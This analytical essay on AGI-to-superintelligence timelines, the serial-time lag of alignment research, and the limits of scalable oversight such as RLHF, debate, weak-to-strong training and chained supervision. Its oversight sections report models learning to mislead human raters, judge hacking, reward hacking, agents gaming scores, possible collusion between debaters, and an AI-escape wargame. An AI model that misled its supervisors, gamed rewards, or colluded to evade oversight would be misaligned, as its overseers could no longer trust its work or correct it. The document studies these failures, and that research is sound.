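The group has since moved its dates for automated research to 2027. Adding the old interval of three years and two months would put superintelligence by early 2031, since that interval started from an Automated Coder, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is a later milestone. Lifland and colleagues evidently expect a shorter interval now, because they think TED-AI, the last milestone before superintelligence, could well arrive before 2028 too.

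Heads of AI companies tend to give dates without saying how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that early versions of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. The 2028 claim is about total capacity, so a very large number of AGIs, each no better than a good engineer, could make it true. Together they would be what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, but they would not meet the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence.

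In November 2026, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down. He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

| Forecast | When made | Starting point | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
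| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AGI in 2027 | By the end of 2027 | Less than a year |
| AI Futures Project's model | December 2025 | Automated Coder in May 2031 | July 2034 | 3 years 2 months between typical dates |
| Altman | February 2026 | None stated | Early versions by about 2028 | None stated |
| Christiano | November 2026 | None stated | One-third chance by November 2027 | Less than a year, if it happens by then |

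The year in Christiano's estimate has to cover both the time until AI takes over AI research and the time from then to superintelligence. If AI took over the research in May 2027, six months would remain. In the worked example, ten doublings take 23 months even at r = 1.2. They would fit into six months only if the first doubling took one month instead of four, or if r were well above 2. Otherwise, superintelligence would have to be less than two doublings away. New chips would help a little over so short a period. All of this is possible, and Christiano himself thinks superintelligence will probably take longer than a year. But his estimate requires a good chance that AI research is automated very soon, and a good chance that the feedback is then much stronger than anyone has measured.

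Other forecasters have given lower odds even for a more modest acceleration. In a small study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (chips and better software combined) would triple in speed by 2029. They answered before the progress of 2026, and AI forecasters have usually been too cautious about benchmarks and revenue. But nobody has a record of predicting the time between AGI and superintelligence, because AGI has not arrived yet.

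Even without an intelligence explosion, getting from AGI to superintelligence need not take long. At 14 index points a year, progress equivalent to ten doublings of software takes a little over three years, and progress equivalent to twenty takes six and a half. That pace depends on companies continuing to add chips as quickly as they do now, and they may not have the money to do so for another decade. If they can keep it up for six or seven years, and superintelligence is twenty doublings beyond AGI, it would arrive about four years later if Naam is right than if r is 1.2. If it is only ten doublings beyond, the difference is just over one year.

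## Why alignment may need years of work that capability does not

If superintelligence follows AGI within a few years, it will be aligned only if people finish the necessary research in time. They might not, because a company that only wants a capable system can skip the work of making it do what people intend. A careful company has to do that work as well as build the same capabilities. How much later it finishes depends on how much extra work there is and how much of it people can do in parallel.

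### The claim on Arbital

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, estimated the delay in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), an entry on the website Arbital. He imagined two projects with equal knowledge of how to build AGI and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned advanced AI. The other takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is the calendar time research takes because each step has to wait for the previous one.

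| Reckless project takes | 50% more would be | Minimum extra time claimed | Careful project takes at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 3 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 6 years | 3 years | 2 years | 8 years |

The minimum stays at two years for any project that would take a reckless team four years or longer.

This probably underestimates the alignment lag. A project could meet Yudkowsky's standard and still fail almost three times in four. The careful project also only has to build an "advanced" AI, which may be much less capable than the superintelligence it is compared with. Making a superintelligence reliably do what people intend would presumably take longer.

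### What a reckless project can leave out

The argument depends on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal. If the thesis is true, making a system more intelligent does not by itself make it aligned. A very capable model will probably understand what its developers meant, but it won't necessarily act on it. Anyone who expects intelligence to bring good intentions, or who thinks developers could safely give a superintelligence some simple goal, has no reason to accept the rest of the argument.

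A careful team has to expect extra work that a reckless team can skip, because the reckless team's system would be just as capable without it. Yudkowsky thought the careful team would need tools for inspecting the system's reasoning, and perhaps a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. People would have to approve the system's major decisions, which would limit it to their speed. The team might be unable to rent computers from Amazon, because it would not trust Amazon with the code. Before the system did anything important, staff would question it at length about the results it predicted. If it did something strange, they would stop to find the cause, whereas a reckless team would try patches until the system ran again.

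Nate Soares, also of MIRI, described the possible delays in more detail. His *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, written in 2017, is about an imaginary company that could have its AI improving itself within a year if it didn't care about the consequences. The company instead tries to add safety features, and each one causes trouble:

- It wants an alarm for dangerous thoughts, but the system's thoughts are spread across many parts that no simple program can read.
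- It forbids the system to think about deceiving people, and the system can then no longer ask its programmers useful questions.
- It discovers that outsiders can easily trick or blackmail the system, and making it more robust takes months of redesign and retraining.

Soares worried mainly that fixing the cause of such a problem takes much longer than removing its symptoms. A team that keeps removing symptoms will eventually get rid of the warning signs without making the system safe.

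Some of the list is out of date. Soares imagined that developers might need huge amounts of training data to give the system a new goal, but people now give language models new tasks in plain English. The items about systems that nobody can read still apply. Soares also warned that the list was narrow. He thought a more likely problem was that a team would see signs of hostile plans in its system and not know how to change them.

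### How strong the engineering comparisons are

The 50% figure comes from ordinary engineering, where strict safety or reliability requirements usually add a lot of time. Yudkowsky compares alignment to launching a space probe that nobody can repair afterwards. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at 100 times the usual cost per line. He also thinks surgery on people takes at least 50% longer than equally complex surgery on large plants would if it were acceptable for a tenth of the plants to die.

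These comparisons are good evidence that safety takes extra effort, but weaker evidence that it takes extra serial time. NASA's hundredfold increase is in cost, and a rich company could hire enough reviewers to check many parts of the code at once. The space probe is better evidence of serial time, because engineers have to test the whole craft again after they change it, so the tests must happen one after another.

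Yudkowsky adds that a careful team can't save effort by protecting only the weak points, because it doesn't know where they are. Before the Challenger disaster, nobody could be sure that the O-rings, the rubber seals on the Space Shuttle's boosters, would be the part to fail. Similarly, unless engineers understand a bridge perfectly, they can't build one that just barely stands and must make everything stronger than necessary.

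He also relies on people's tendency to underestimate how long their work will take. In one experiment he recalls, students gave nearly the same dates for the "best case" and the "average case", and usually finished slightly later than their worst-case dates. Early alignment research had similar delays. Paul Christiano says his 2017 timetables for two alignment projects with language models at OpenAI were about 2.5 times too optimistic. But reckless projects run late too. If careful and reckless projects both take 2.5 times as long as planned, the gap between them grows in years but stays the same as a percentage.

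If alignment is not trivial, it seems very likely to take some extra time. 50% more time is a reasonable guess, but only a guess. The argument assumes that the careful team already knows roughly what to do. If it first has to make basic discoveries, the delay could be far longer.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

Soares expects that such discoveries are necessary, and that adding people will not speed them up much. He illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four problems that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them.

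If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the four long problems. If someone makes AGI arrive two years sooner, they will be a year short of completion, even if that person also completed all 900 years of parallel work. Soares argued against researchers who justify work on AI capabilities by saying that it helps alignment even more. In his view, they use up scarce calendar time to get more of the parallel work done, although parallel work was never the obstacle.

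In Soares' model, the two kinds of work go on side by side. Often, though, nobody can divide up a problem until someone has worked out how to state it, so the parallel work has to wait. The times then add up:

T = S + P/N

Here *T* is the total time in years, *S* is the number of serial years, *P* is the number of researcher-years of work that people can do in parallel, and *N* is the number of researchers. The table uses invented values of S = 10 and P = 600.

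| Researchers | Serial part | Parallel part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 years | 30 years | 40 years |
| 200 | 10 years | 3 years | 13 years |
| 2,000 | 10 years | 0.3 years | 10.3 years |

Going from 20 researchers to 200 saves 27 years, while going from 200 to 2,000 saves less than three. No number of researchers can bring the total below ten years. An older estimate, repeated in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 300. With these values, 300 people would need 12 years and 3,000 would need 10.2. So even if some of the work is serial, recruitment saves a very small field a lot of time, but the savings soon become small.

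Soares thinks even this formula overstates how much large teams help with foundational problems, because a hundred competent physicists could not together have done Einstein's work. He finds it hard to imagine general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without one person spending years rethinking the basic concepts more or less alone. He also believes that sciences often grow up around subtly wrong concepts, until a new generation has learned enough to see the problem and is young enough to start afresh. He sees this pattern in mathematical analysis, the study of mathematical proof, and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such fresh starts, five years would not be nearly enough, however many people joined the field.

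The history of physics is more mixed than this suggests. Quantum theory began in 1900 and remained in a poor state for 25 years, but then several physicists, building quickly on each other's results, developed most of the modern theory in about two years. The mix of people seems to matter as well as the number. The economist Trammell (2026) suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Soares's examples are also among the deepest theories ever found, and alignment may not require anything that deep.

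### Why capability research may meet this limit less

A serial limit causes a lag only if it affects alignment more than capability. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013; FAI means "friendly AI"), Yudkowsky argued that it would, because alignment is more mathematical and depends more on insight, while the builders of an unaligned AI "can more easily cobble together lots of pieces". He also expected them to benefit more from raw computing power. When critics pressed him, he put the odds that alignment contains hard-to-divide problems between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which leaves a 20% to 33% chance that it doesn't.

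AI's development since then fits his description of capability research. A thousand teams can each try a change to a training method and learn within days whether it raised a benchmark score. Customers soon show whether a new model is useful, and their money funds the next round. Any design that works will do, so if one approach fails, another team may succeed with a different one. But an alignment method has to work on the particular system that somebody builds, and no benchmark can measure how that system behaves where nobody can check.

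But capability research has serial steps too, such as training runs. Trammell argues that only a limited number of AI researchers can work usefully at once, that only better tools for dividing up the work can raise this limit, and that economists' models of an intelligence explosion omit it. If he is right about the limit's importance, superintelligence could arrive later than those models imply, giving alignment research more time. The lag depends on how many more serial years alignment research needs than capability research, so if capability research needed six serial years instead of two, the lag would be four years shorter.

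Yudkowsky concluded that slower economic growth would be good news, because growth speeds up work that can be done in parallel. The formula only partly supports this conclusion. Suppose capability research needs two serial years and three parallel ones, so superintelligence is five years away. With 2,000 researchers, alignment takes 10.3 years, a lag of 5.3 years. If both fields double in size, superintelligence arrives after 3.5 years and alignment after 10.15, so the lag grows to 6.65 years. But if alignment starts with only 200 researchers, doubling both fields takes a year and a half off each and the lag stays at eight years, while with fewer than 200 the lag would shrink.

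In 2013, one of Yudkowsky's readers made much the same point about computer chips. The reader argued that chip research was so well funded that it had probably already gained most of what it could from adding people, while alignment research had hardly begun to. Alignment is still the much smaller field.

### Whether alignment research is really serial

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes almost the opposite view from Soares. Its alignment team sketches a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe, and looks for holes that researchers could fill. One sketch covers "debate", a method that trains an AI in a game meant to reward honest answers. A developer would have to show that the AI has learned to play the game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the AI will behave much the same after training, and that being right most of the time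 is safe enough. Specialists in game theory, statistics or psychology can work on one of these without mastering the rest. UK AISI describes most of its open questions as "parallelizable and modular", and says the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists.

Governments, companies and philanthropists have put some money into this approach. The Alignment Project is a fund of over £15 million, and UK AISI says the grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If most of the remaining work is of this kind, *S* is small and more funding can get the work done much sooner.

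However, the problems' independence is partly assumed. One team can study the rules of the debate game because it assumes that another will find the situations in which a trained AI misbehaves. If the second team fails, the first team's results may be of little use. Some problems also delay the whole plan. In certain debates, a dishonest AI can quickly make an argument so tangled that an honest one can't refute it in a reasonable time. UK AISI is optimistic about finding a solution, but until someone does, theory predicts that debate will not produce even approximate honesty. This looks like one of Soares' serial problems, although it may take two years instead of 25.

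Soares agrees that people can observe existing models in parallel. He says that an army of researchers with good enough tools might understand fairly well what an AI is thinking, though he doubts this will happen. The two sides disagree mainly about whether alignment needs a new theory before the experiments can succeed. One of Soares' readers objected that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide, citing rapid technical progress in wartime. The reply was that engineers can work in parallel once someone has found the basic approach, and that nobody has found one for alignment. By that standard, UK AISI's questions would have to be the right ones, and nobody will know whether they are until they lead to a method that works.

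Serial time may not be fixed either. Another of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that institutions such as peer review already help many people contribute to work that would otherwise go step by step. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* argues that growth should favour serial research, because researchers who lose less time to driving and chores get further in their careers before someone new has to start from scratch. Better tools have the same effect, and AI that did the thinking itself might shorten the serial steps far more. The steps would still have to follow one another, but these possibilities make it hard to turn "25 serial years" into a date.

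### Whether alignment pays for itself

Another objection is that alignment adds no time because companies have to do it anyway. A model that ignores its instructions is a bad product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using scores based on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI as a first step towards alignment, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

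People dispute how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. One critic argued that it was practically the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less famous GPT-3, and that Christiano's work had therefore helped start an expensive race between companies. Christiano replied that ordinary training on good conversations would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use. If the critic is right, some alignment work pays for itself but also brings superintelligence closer. RLHF is a weaker example of alignment work that pays for itself if Christiano is right.

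Alignment training can also make a model slightly worse at other things, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared six models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy on a test of linguistic ability in 101 languages fell by between 1 and 9.5 percentage points on average. Between one generation and the next, the loss halved in Alibaba's Qwen models but doubled in Google's Gemma models. This is a narrow measure, because post-training has many purposes besides alignment and the test covers only one kind of ability. The paper also did not measure how long the training took to develop. Companies evidently think the loss is worth accepting, since nearly all of them release assistants instead of raw text predictors.

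The commercial argument is stronger for more powerful systems. *Want to win the AGI race?* predicts an intense public reaction to AGI, which could prevent companies from deploying it unless they have a convincing solution to alignment. Alignment might then be the bottleneck for AGI itself, and the company that solved it would win the market. The essay adds that society may even become too cautious, citing the reaction to the pandemic as a precedent.

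Pressure of this kind would certainly bring money and talent into the field, but they might go to the wrong problems. Customers and officials reward behaviour that they can see is good, and Christiano himself accepts that RLHF can produce a model whose actions look fine but are bad. A company could meet the demand for reassurance with a model that passes every test, without solving the cases where nobody can judge the result. It could also use an unaligned system for internal research without ever selling it. Even if the public did stop companies from deploying unaligned AI, that would not shorten the alignment research, and the companies would have to wait for it.

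So commercial incentives probably lead companies to fund the easier part of alignment, which covers work that customers can check. These incentives are a good reason to doubt that a careful company would need 50% more time to build an assistant for office work. They are much less reassuring about superintelligence, because customers couldn't check much of its work.

### Whether early work counts

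Some people believe that most useful alignment research will happen at "crunch time", just before dangerous systems arrive, and that today's work hardly matters. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that people who say this have probably run out of ideas, but says the view would make sense if AI is going to do most of the research. Christiano, for a different reason, expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous, because only those will show realistic forms of reward hacking and deception.

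Soares replies that there will be too little time by then. He expects a handful of years at best between the first crude AGI and disaster. Famous scientists may rush into the field and governments may pay for whatever its researchers want, but in the formula this only raises *N*.

The history of RLHF gives some support to both of them. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, and he and his colleagues had it working by 2017. An early attempt with language models that year was unpromising because the models were too weak. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. A fairly simple method took seven years to go from an idea to a famous product, which suggests that even experimental alignment research has long stretches of work that must be done in sequence. But the team was small, and it spent some of that time waiting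 for better models. A large team that started in 2020 might have needed only a year or two.

When useful alignment work starts can matter as much as how long it takes. Suppose AGI arrives at the beginning of 2028 and superintelligence at the beginning of 2031, and 2,000 researchers face the ten serial years of the earlier example. If their useful work began in 2021, they would finish in spring 2031, a few months late. If it can't begin until AGI exists, they would finish in spring 2038, seven years late. But people who think useful work can't begin until then usually expect experiments on real systems to produce results quickly. With two serial years instead of ten, the researchers could start in 2028 and finish in spring 2030, months before superintelligence.

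A long lag is therefore likely only if alignment needs many years of serial work and most of that work is still to be done. Soares believes both. The argument that alignment needs many serial years rests mostly on analogy with other sciences, and it is weaker if alignment turns out to be an engineering problem. It is easier to accept that most of the work remains, since even UK AISI, which is optimistic about parallel work, says that no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond AGI.

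## Why supervision that works on human-level AI may fail above it

Much of the unfinished alignment research concerns supervision. Companies align today's models by having people judge the models' output, which works as long as those people can tell good work from bad. A superintelligence would often produce work that nobody could judge. Its developers would need another way to supervise it, and the time they spend looking for one is part of the alignment lag.

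### Training from human judgement

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people rating a sample of a model's outputs or choosing the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, because people could not rate millions of outputs. The main model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the main model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well.

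None of these steps measures whether an output is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, how people rate it, and how the reward model scores it. The reward model learns people's mistakes along with their good judgements. If raters tend to approve answers that sound confident, the reward model will too, and the main model will learn to sound confident.

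Suppose a bank wants a model to rewrite the program that calculates interest on savings. The new code runs to 5,000 lines and the rater has ten minutes, so she runs two simple tests and reads a few pages. The model makes 100 attempts, and training makes the kinds she approves more common in proportion. (The figures are invented.)

| Kind of program | Before training | Rater's verdict | After training |
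|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | Approves | 40 |
| Wrong only for accounts opened on 29 February | 30 | Approves | 60 |
| Crashes at once | 50 | Rejects | 0 |

Training has doubled the number of correct programs. But the rater caught 50 of the 80 wrong programs before training and now catches none of the 60 wrong ones, so she approves everything, just as she would if the model were perfect.

The result is worse if the flawed version scores slightly higher, perhaps because it is shorter and easier to read. Training then favours that version until the model writes hardly any correct programs. If the rater starts testing leap years, training removes that flaw but leaves the ones she still doesn't test for. UK AISI expects training to have the same effect on AI systems that do research, so that their mistakes are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

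Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. They recruited ten students who knew Python and gave them ten minutes to judge each program. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers trained a model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. After this training, the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points while the programs' correctness barely changed, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

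In a second task, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text. They approved 41% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained and 65% afterwards, because it had learned to pick out or invent evidence for whatever answer it gave. The models were small and the raters were hurried. Raters with a whole afternoon would have caught more wrong answers, but extra time helps only if the rater could eventually understand the work.

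Companies increasingly use AI judges because they are cheaper than people, but these judges can fail in the same way. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school arithmetic and rewarded them when a somewhat larger model accepted their solutions. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge accepted 57% of answers at first and 91% after training, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. In another pairing, the judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out the numbers 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41.

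### Four proposals and what they assume

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes two options for tasks where human approval no longer indicates correctness. Developers can improve the supervision (scalable oversight), or they can train the AI on easier tasks that people can judge and rely on it to behave equally well on harder ones. The paper stresses that the second option requires developers to predict how the AI will generalise, since they cannot test it directly on the harder tasks.

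**Breaking tasks into parts.** One person could check how the bank's program handles leap years, another could check its rounding, and a third could check how the pieces fit together. In iterated amplification, a version of this approach, developers combine answers to easier questions into a training signal for a hard one, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward modelling, in which reward models help to train more capable successors.

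All of this assumes that correct parts make a correct whole. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives a counterexample from science benchmarks. Instead of analysing a problem, a model could find the number by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains the answer. Every step is correct, but the model does none of the analysis the problem was meant to test. An automatic checker looked for faulty steps, but only about 42% of the solutions it flagged used this kind of shortcut.

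**AI-assisted critique.** A second AI could point out flaws to the rater. If it says that interest is wrong for accounts opened on 29 February, she can confirm this in a minute. The method assumes that flaws are easy to confirm once pointed out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also made up problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own outputs were harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether greater capability helps the supervisor overall.

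In **debate**, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly. It also depends on the two AIs really opposing each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

In **weak-to-strong generalization**, a strong model is trained on a weaker model's labels, including the wrong ones. This can work if the strong model can already produce the right answers because of its earlier training, and the labels only need to identify the task.

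### Experiments with debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on non-experts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and each participant chose a claim before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single AI arguing for one answer, right or wrong, did not raise it.

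But guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a training signal that is wrong more than 40% of the time would reinforce a lot of bad behaviour. Carro and colleagues got the best result, 65.3%, by combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident votes.

AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. Expanding panels from three AI judges to seven brought no significant gain. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) suggests that adding judges helps little because copies of one model make nearly the same mistakes, and even judges from different model families make overlapping ones.

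Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps an AI judge. They had a strong model answer coding or logic problems, another copy of it act as critic, and a weaker model judge whether the answers were right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked much less when it had a critique.

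When the critic helped, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This error matters more than rejecting correct answers, because it teaches the model that the flaw is acceptable, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward.

A superintelligent critic would easily be better than a human judge at spotting wrong answers. But the judge would also have to be able to check the critic's objections, which is harder to ensure. If an objection to a million lines of code takes a year to understand, the judge can only trust it or ignore it.

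These experiments used debate to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge worked alone, the model's score kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers then added a critic that was rewarded whenever the judge rejected the answer, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

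| What the model trained on | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the accuracy lost by using a weaker judge instead of the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the recovered accuracy, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

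This is good evidence that debate can make a weak judge more useful in training, but the training needed careful tuning. Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the answer was wrong. The limit prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also warn that people supervising a superintelligence may face different problems from an AI supervising a similar AI.

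### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers usually measure weak-to-strong generalization by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

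In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly GPT-2's level. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models, so it did more than copy the weaker model's labels. When the researchers also trained it to be confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels, it recovered nearly 80%. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is a reward model's job, strong models usually recovered only about 10%. No method worked consistently on every task.

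AI agents have since done much better than humans on this problem. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days on it with small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production. Anthropic also found that its agents sometimes raised the score in ways the designers had not intended, so a high score may not mean that the method works elsewhere.

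A strong model may not even need outside supervision. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a training method that uses no outside labels. On two benchmarks, it did as well as training on correct answers, and on a third it did better than training on ordinary people's labels. This supports the idea that models already contain a good deal of knowledge that supervision only has to bring out.

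Burns and colleagues give two reasons why drawing out a model's knowledge may be harder when the model is superhuman. First, today's models learned from text by people who were good at the tasks being tested, so the knowledge that the experiments try to draw out was already in that text. No such text exists for abilities that no human has. Second, a superhuman model will be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. Because human labels contain errors, a model that predicts those errors matches the labels better than one that gives the truth, so training on labels alone favours the model that reproduces the errors.

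Even perfect labels would not be enough if people can only label easy tasks. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on a kind of data they had not seen in training. With the best method, models trained by a weak teacher scored only 0.23 percentage points lower than models trained on correct labels. Much of the remaining loss came from the change in data, and correct labels for the training data did not remove it.

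### How success changes as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models can supervise stronger ones. They had models play games in which a guard tries to stop or catch an opponent. They rated the players using Elo, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. They took each model's general ability from a website where people compare chatbots, then estimated how often a guard would succeed against an opponent whose general ability was rated 400 points higher.

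| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help the other players find the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate seems by far the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Success rates fall further as the opponent gets stronger.

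The trends are more encouraging than the results themselves. In debate and the role-play, stronger guards did better but stronger opponents hardly did, so it may be possible to design supervision that improves as AI does. In the code game, however, general ability helped the opponent more than the guard. All four games were simple, and the opponents misbehaved only because the researchers had told them to.

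It is also unclear whether supervision fails because of the gap in ability between the judge and the model or because the judge is poor. Kenton and colleagues say that models exploit a judge more when it is weaker than they are. Wang found that the amount by which training corrupted a judge's verdicts depended on the judge's initial quality, while the gap had no clear effect. If Wang is right, companies can make progress by building better AI judges. But nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are much weaker than the model.

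### The cost of handing supervision up

Developers might cross a wide capability gap in small steps. People would align a model slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help align a slightly better one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tested this by using models of intermediate size as teachers. This worked substantially better than a single jump on chess puzzles, but only slightly better on language tasks and no better on predicting people's preferences. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also found that labels from a weaker model helped most when it was close in size to the strong model.

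The chain works only if every step does. If each of five steps independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For a 90% chance overall, each step would need about a 98% chance of success.

The steps may not be independent. If developers use the same method throughout and it either works at every step or at none, the overall chance of success could be close to 90%. Catching failures also helps. If developers catch half of them and can retry those steps, each step eventually succeeds about 95% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds about 76% of the time. But a misaligned model that supervises its successor may hide the failures developers need to catch.

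Smaller steps are safer individually, but there are more of them. Engels and colleagues' formula gives a guard's chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where *G* and *H* are the guard's and opponent's ratings at the game. Suppose people have to supervise an AI 800 points above them, and a guard has a 600-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides.

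| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | All steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 100 | 95% | 65% |
| 20 | 40 | 96% | 46% |

Four steps are best in this example, and they still fail about a third of the time. If the guard had no advantage at equal ability, a single jump would succeed 1% of the time and four steps only 0.3%. Handing supervision up in steps therefore helps when the method already favours the supervisor, but otherwise makes failure more likely.

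Using each model to supervise the next also takes time, because nobody can safely use a model as a supervisor before checking it, so the checks have to happen one after another. If each check takes three months, five steps take a careful company 15 months longer than a rival that trains the same models without checking them.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The main reply to all these worries is that checking work is usually easier than doing it. Anyone can confirm that a sudoku solution is right, however long it took to find. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argues that this is also true of academic research, including alignment research, though he says nobody really knows how well the proposed methods of scalable oversight work. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says these methods are viable only if checking work is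 easier than producing it.

The condition clearly holds for formal proofs. If an AI writes a proof in a language that a computer can read, a small program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. For example, a proof that the bank's program follows its specification doesn't show that the program handles leap years correctly if the specification ignores them.

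Supervision is also easier when outcomes can be measured. Engineers can test whether a chip is faster without understanding its design. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei expects AI to become much better at tasks with checkable results than at others. If he is right, capability will grow fastest where supervision is easiest, and good results there will be weak evidence about other tasks.

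However, checking is not always easier than generating. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* uses the example of computer programs that eventually stop. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. The familiar examples, such as sudoku, come from a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy the solutions are to check. Safety may be similar. A programmer can easily write harmless code, but an inspector may find it very hard to show that a stranger's code contains nothing harmful.

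Checking a design can also be easier than producing it and still be too hard. If human engineers would need 1,000 years to produce a design and ten years to check it, checking is a hundred times easier, but no company would wait ten years. AI assistants could shorten that time if their developers had already aligned them.

Work is hardest to check when its results come late or only once. A pension reform may look sound for 20 years before it fails, and a government can't fight the same war twice to compare strategies. Some research is easier to check because colleagues can rerun the experiments, but *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that they can do little more with conceptual work than think about it. They also may not learn for years whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

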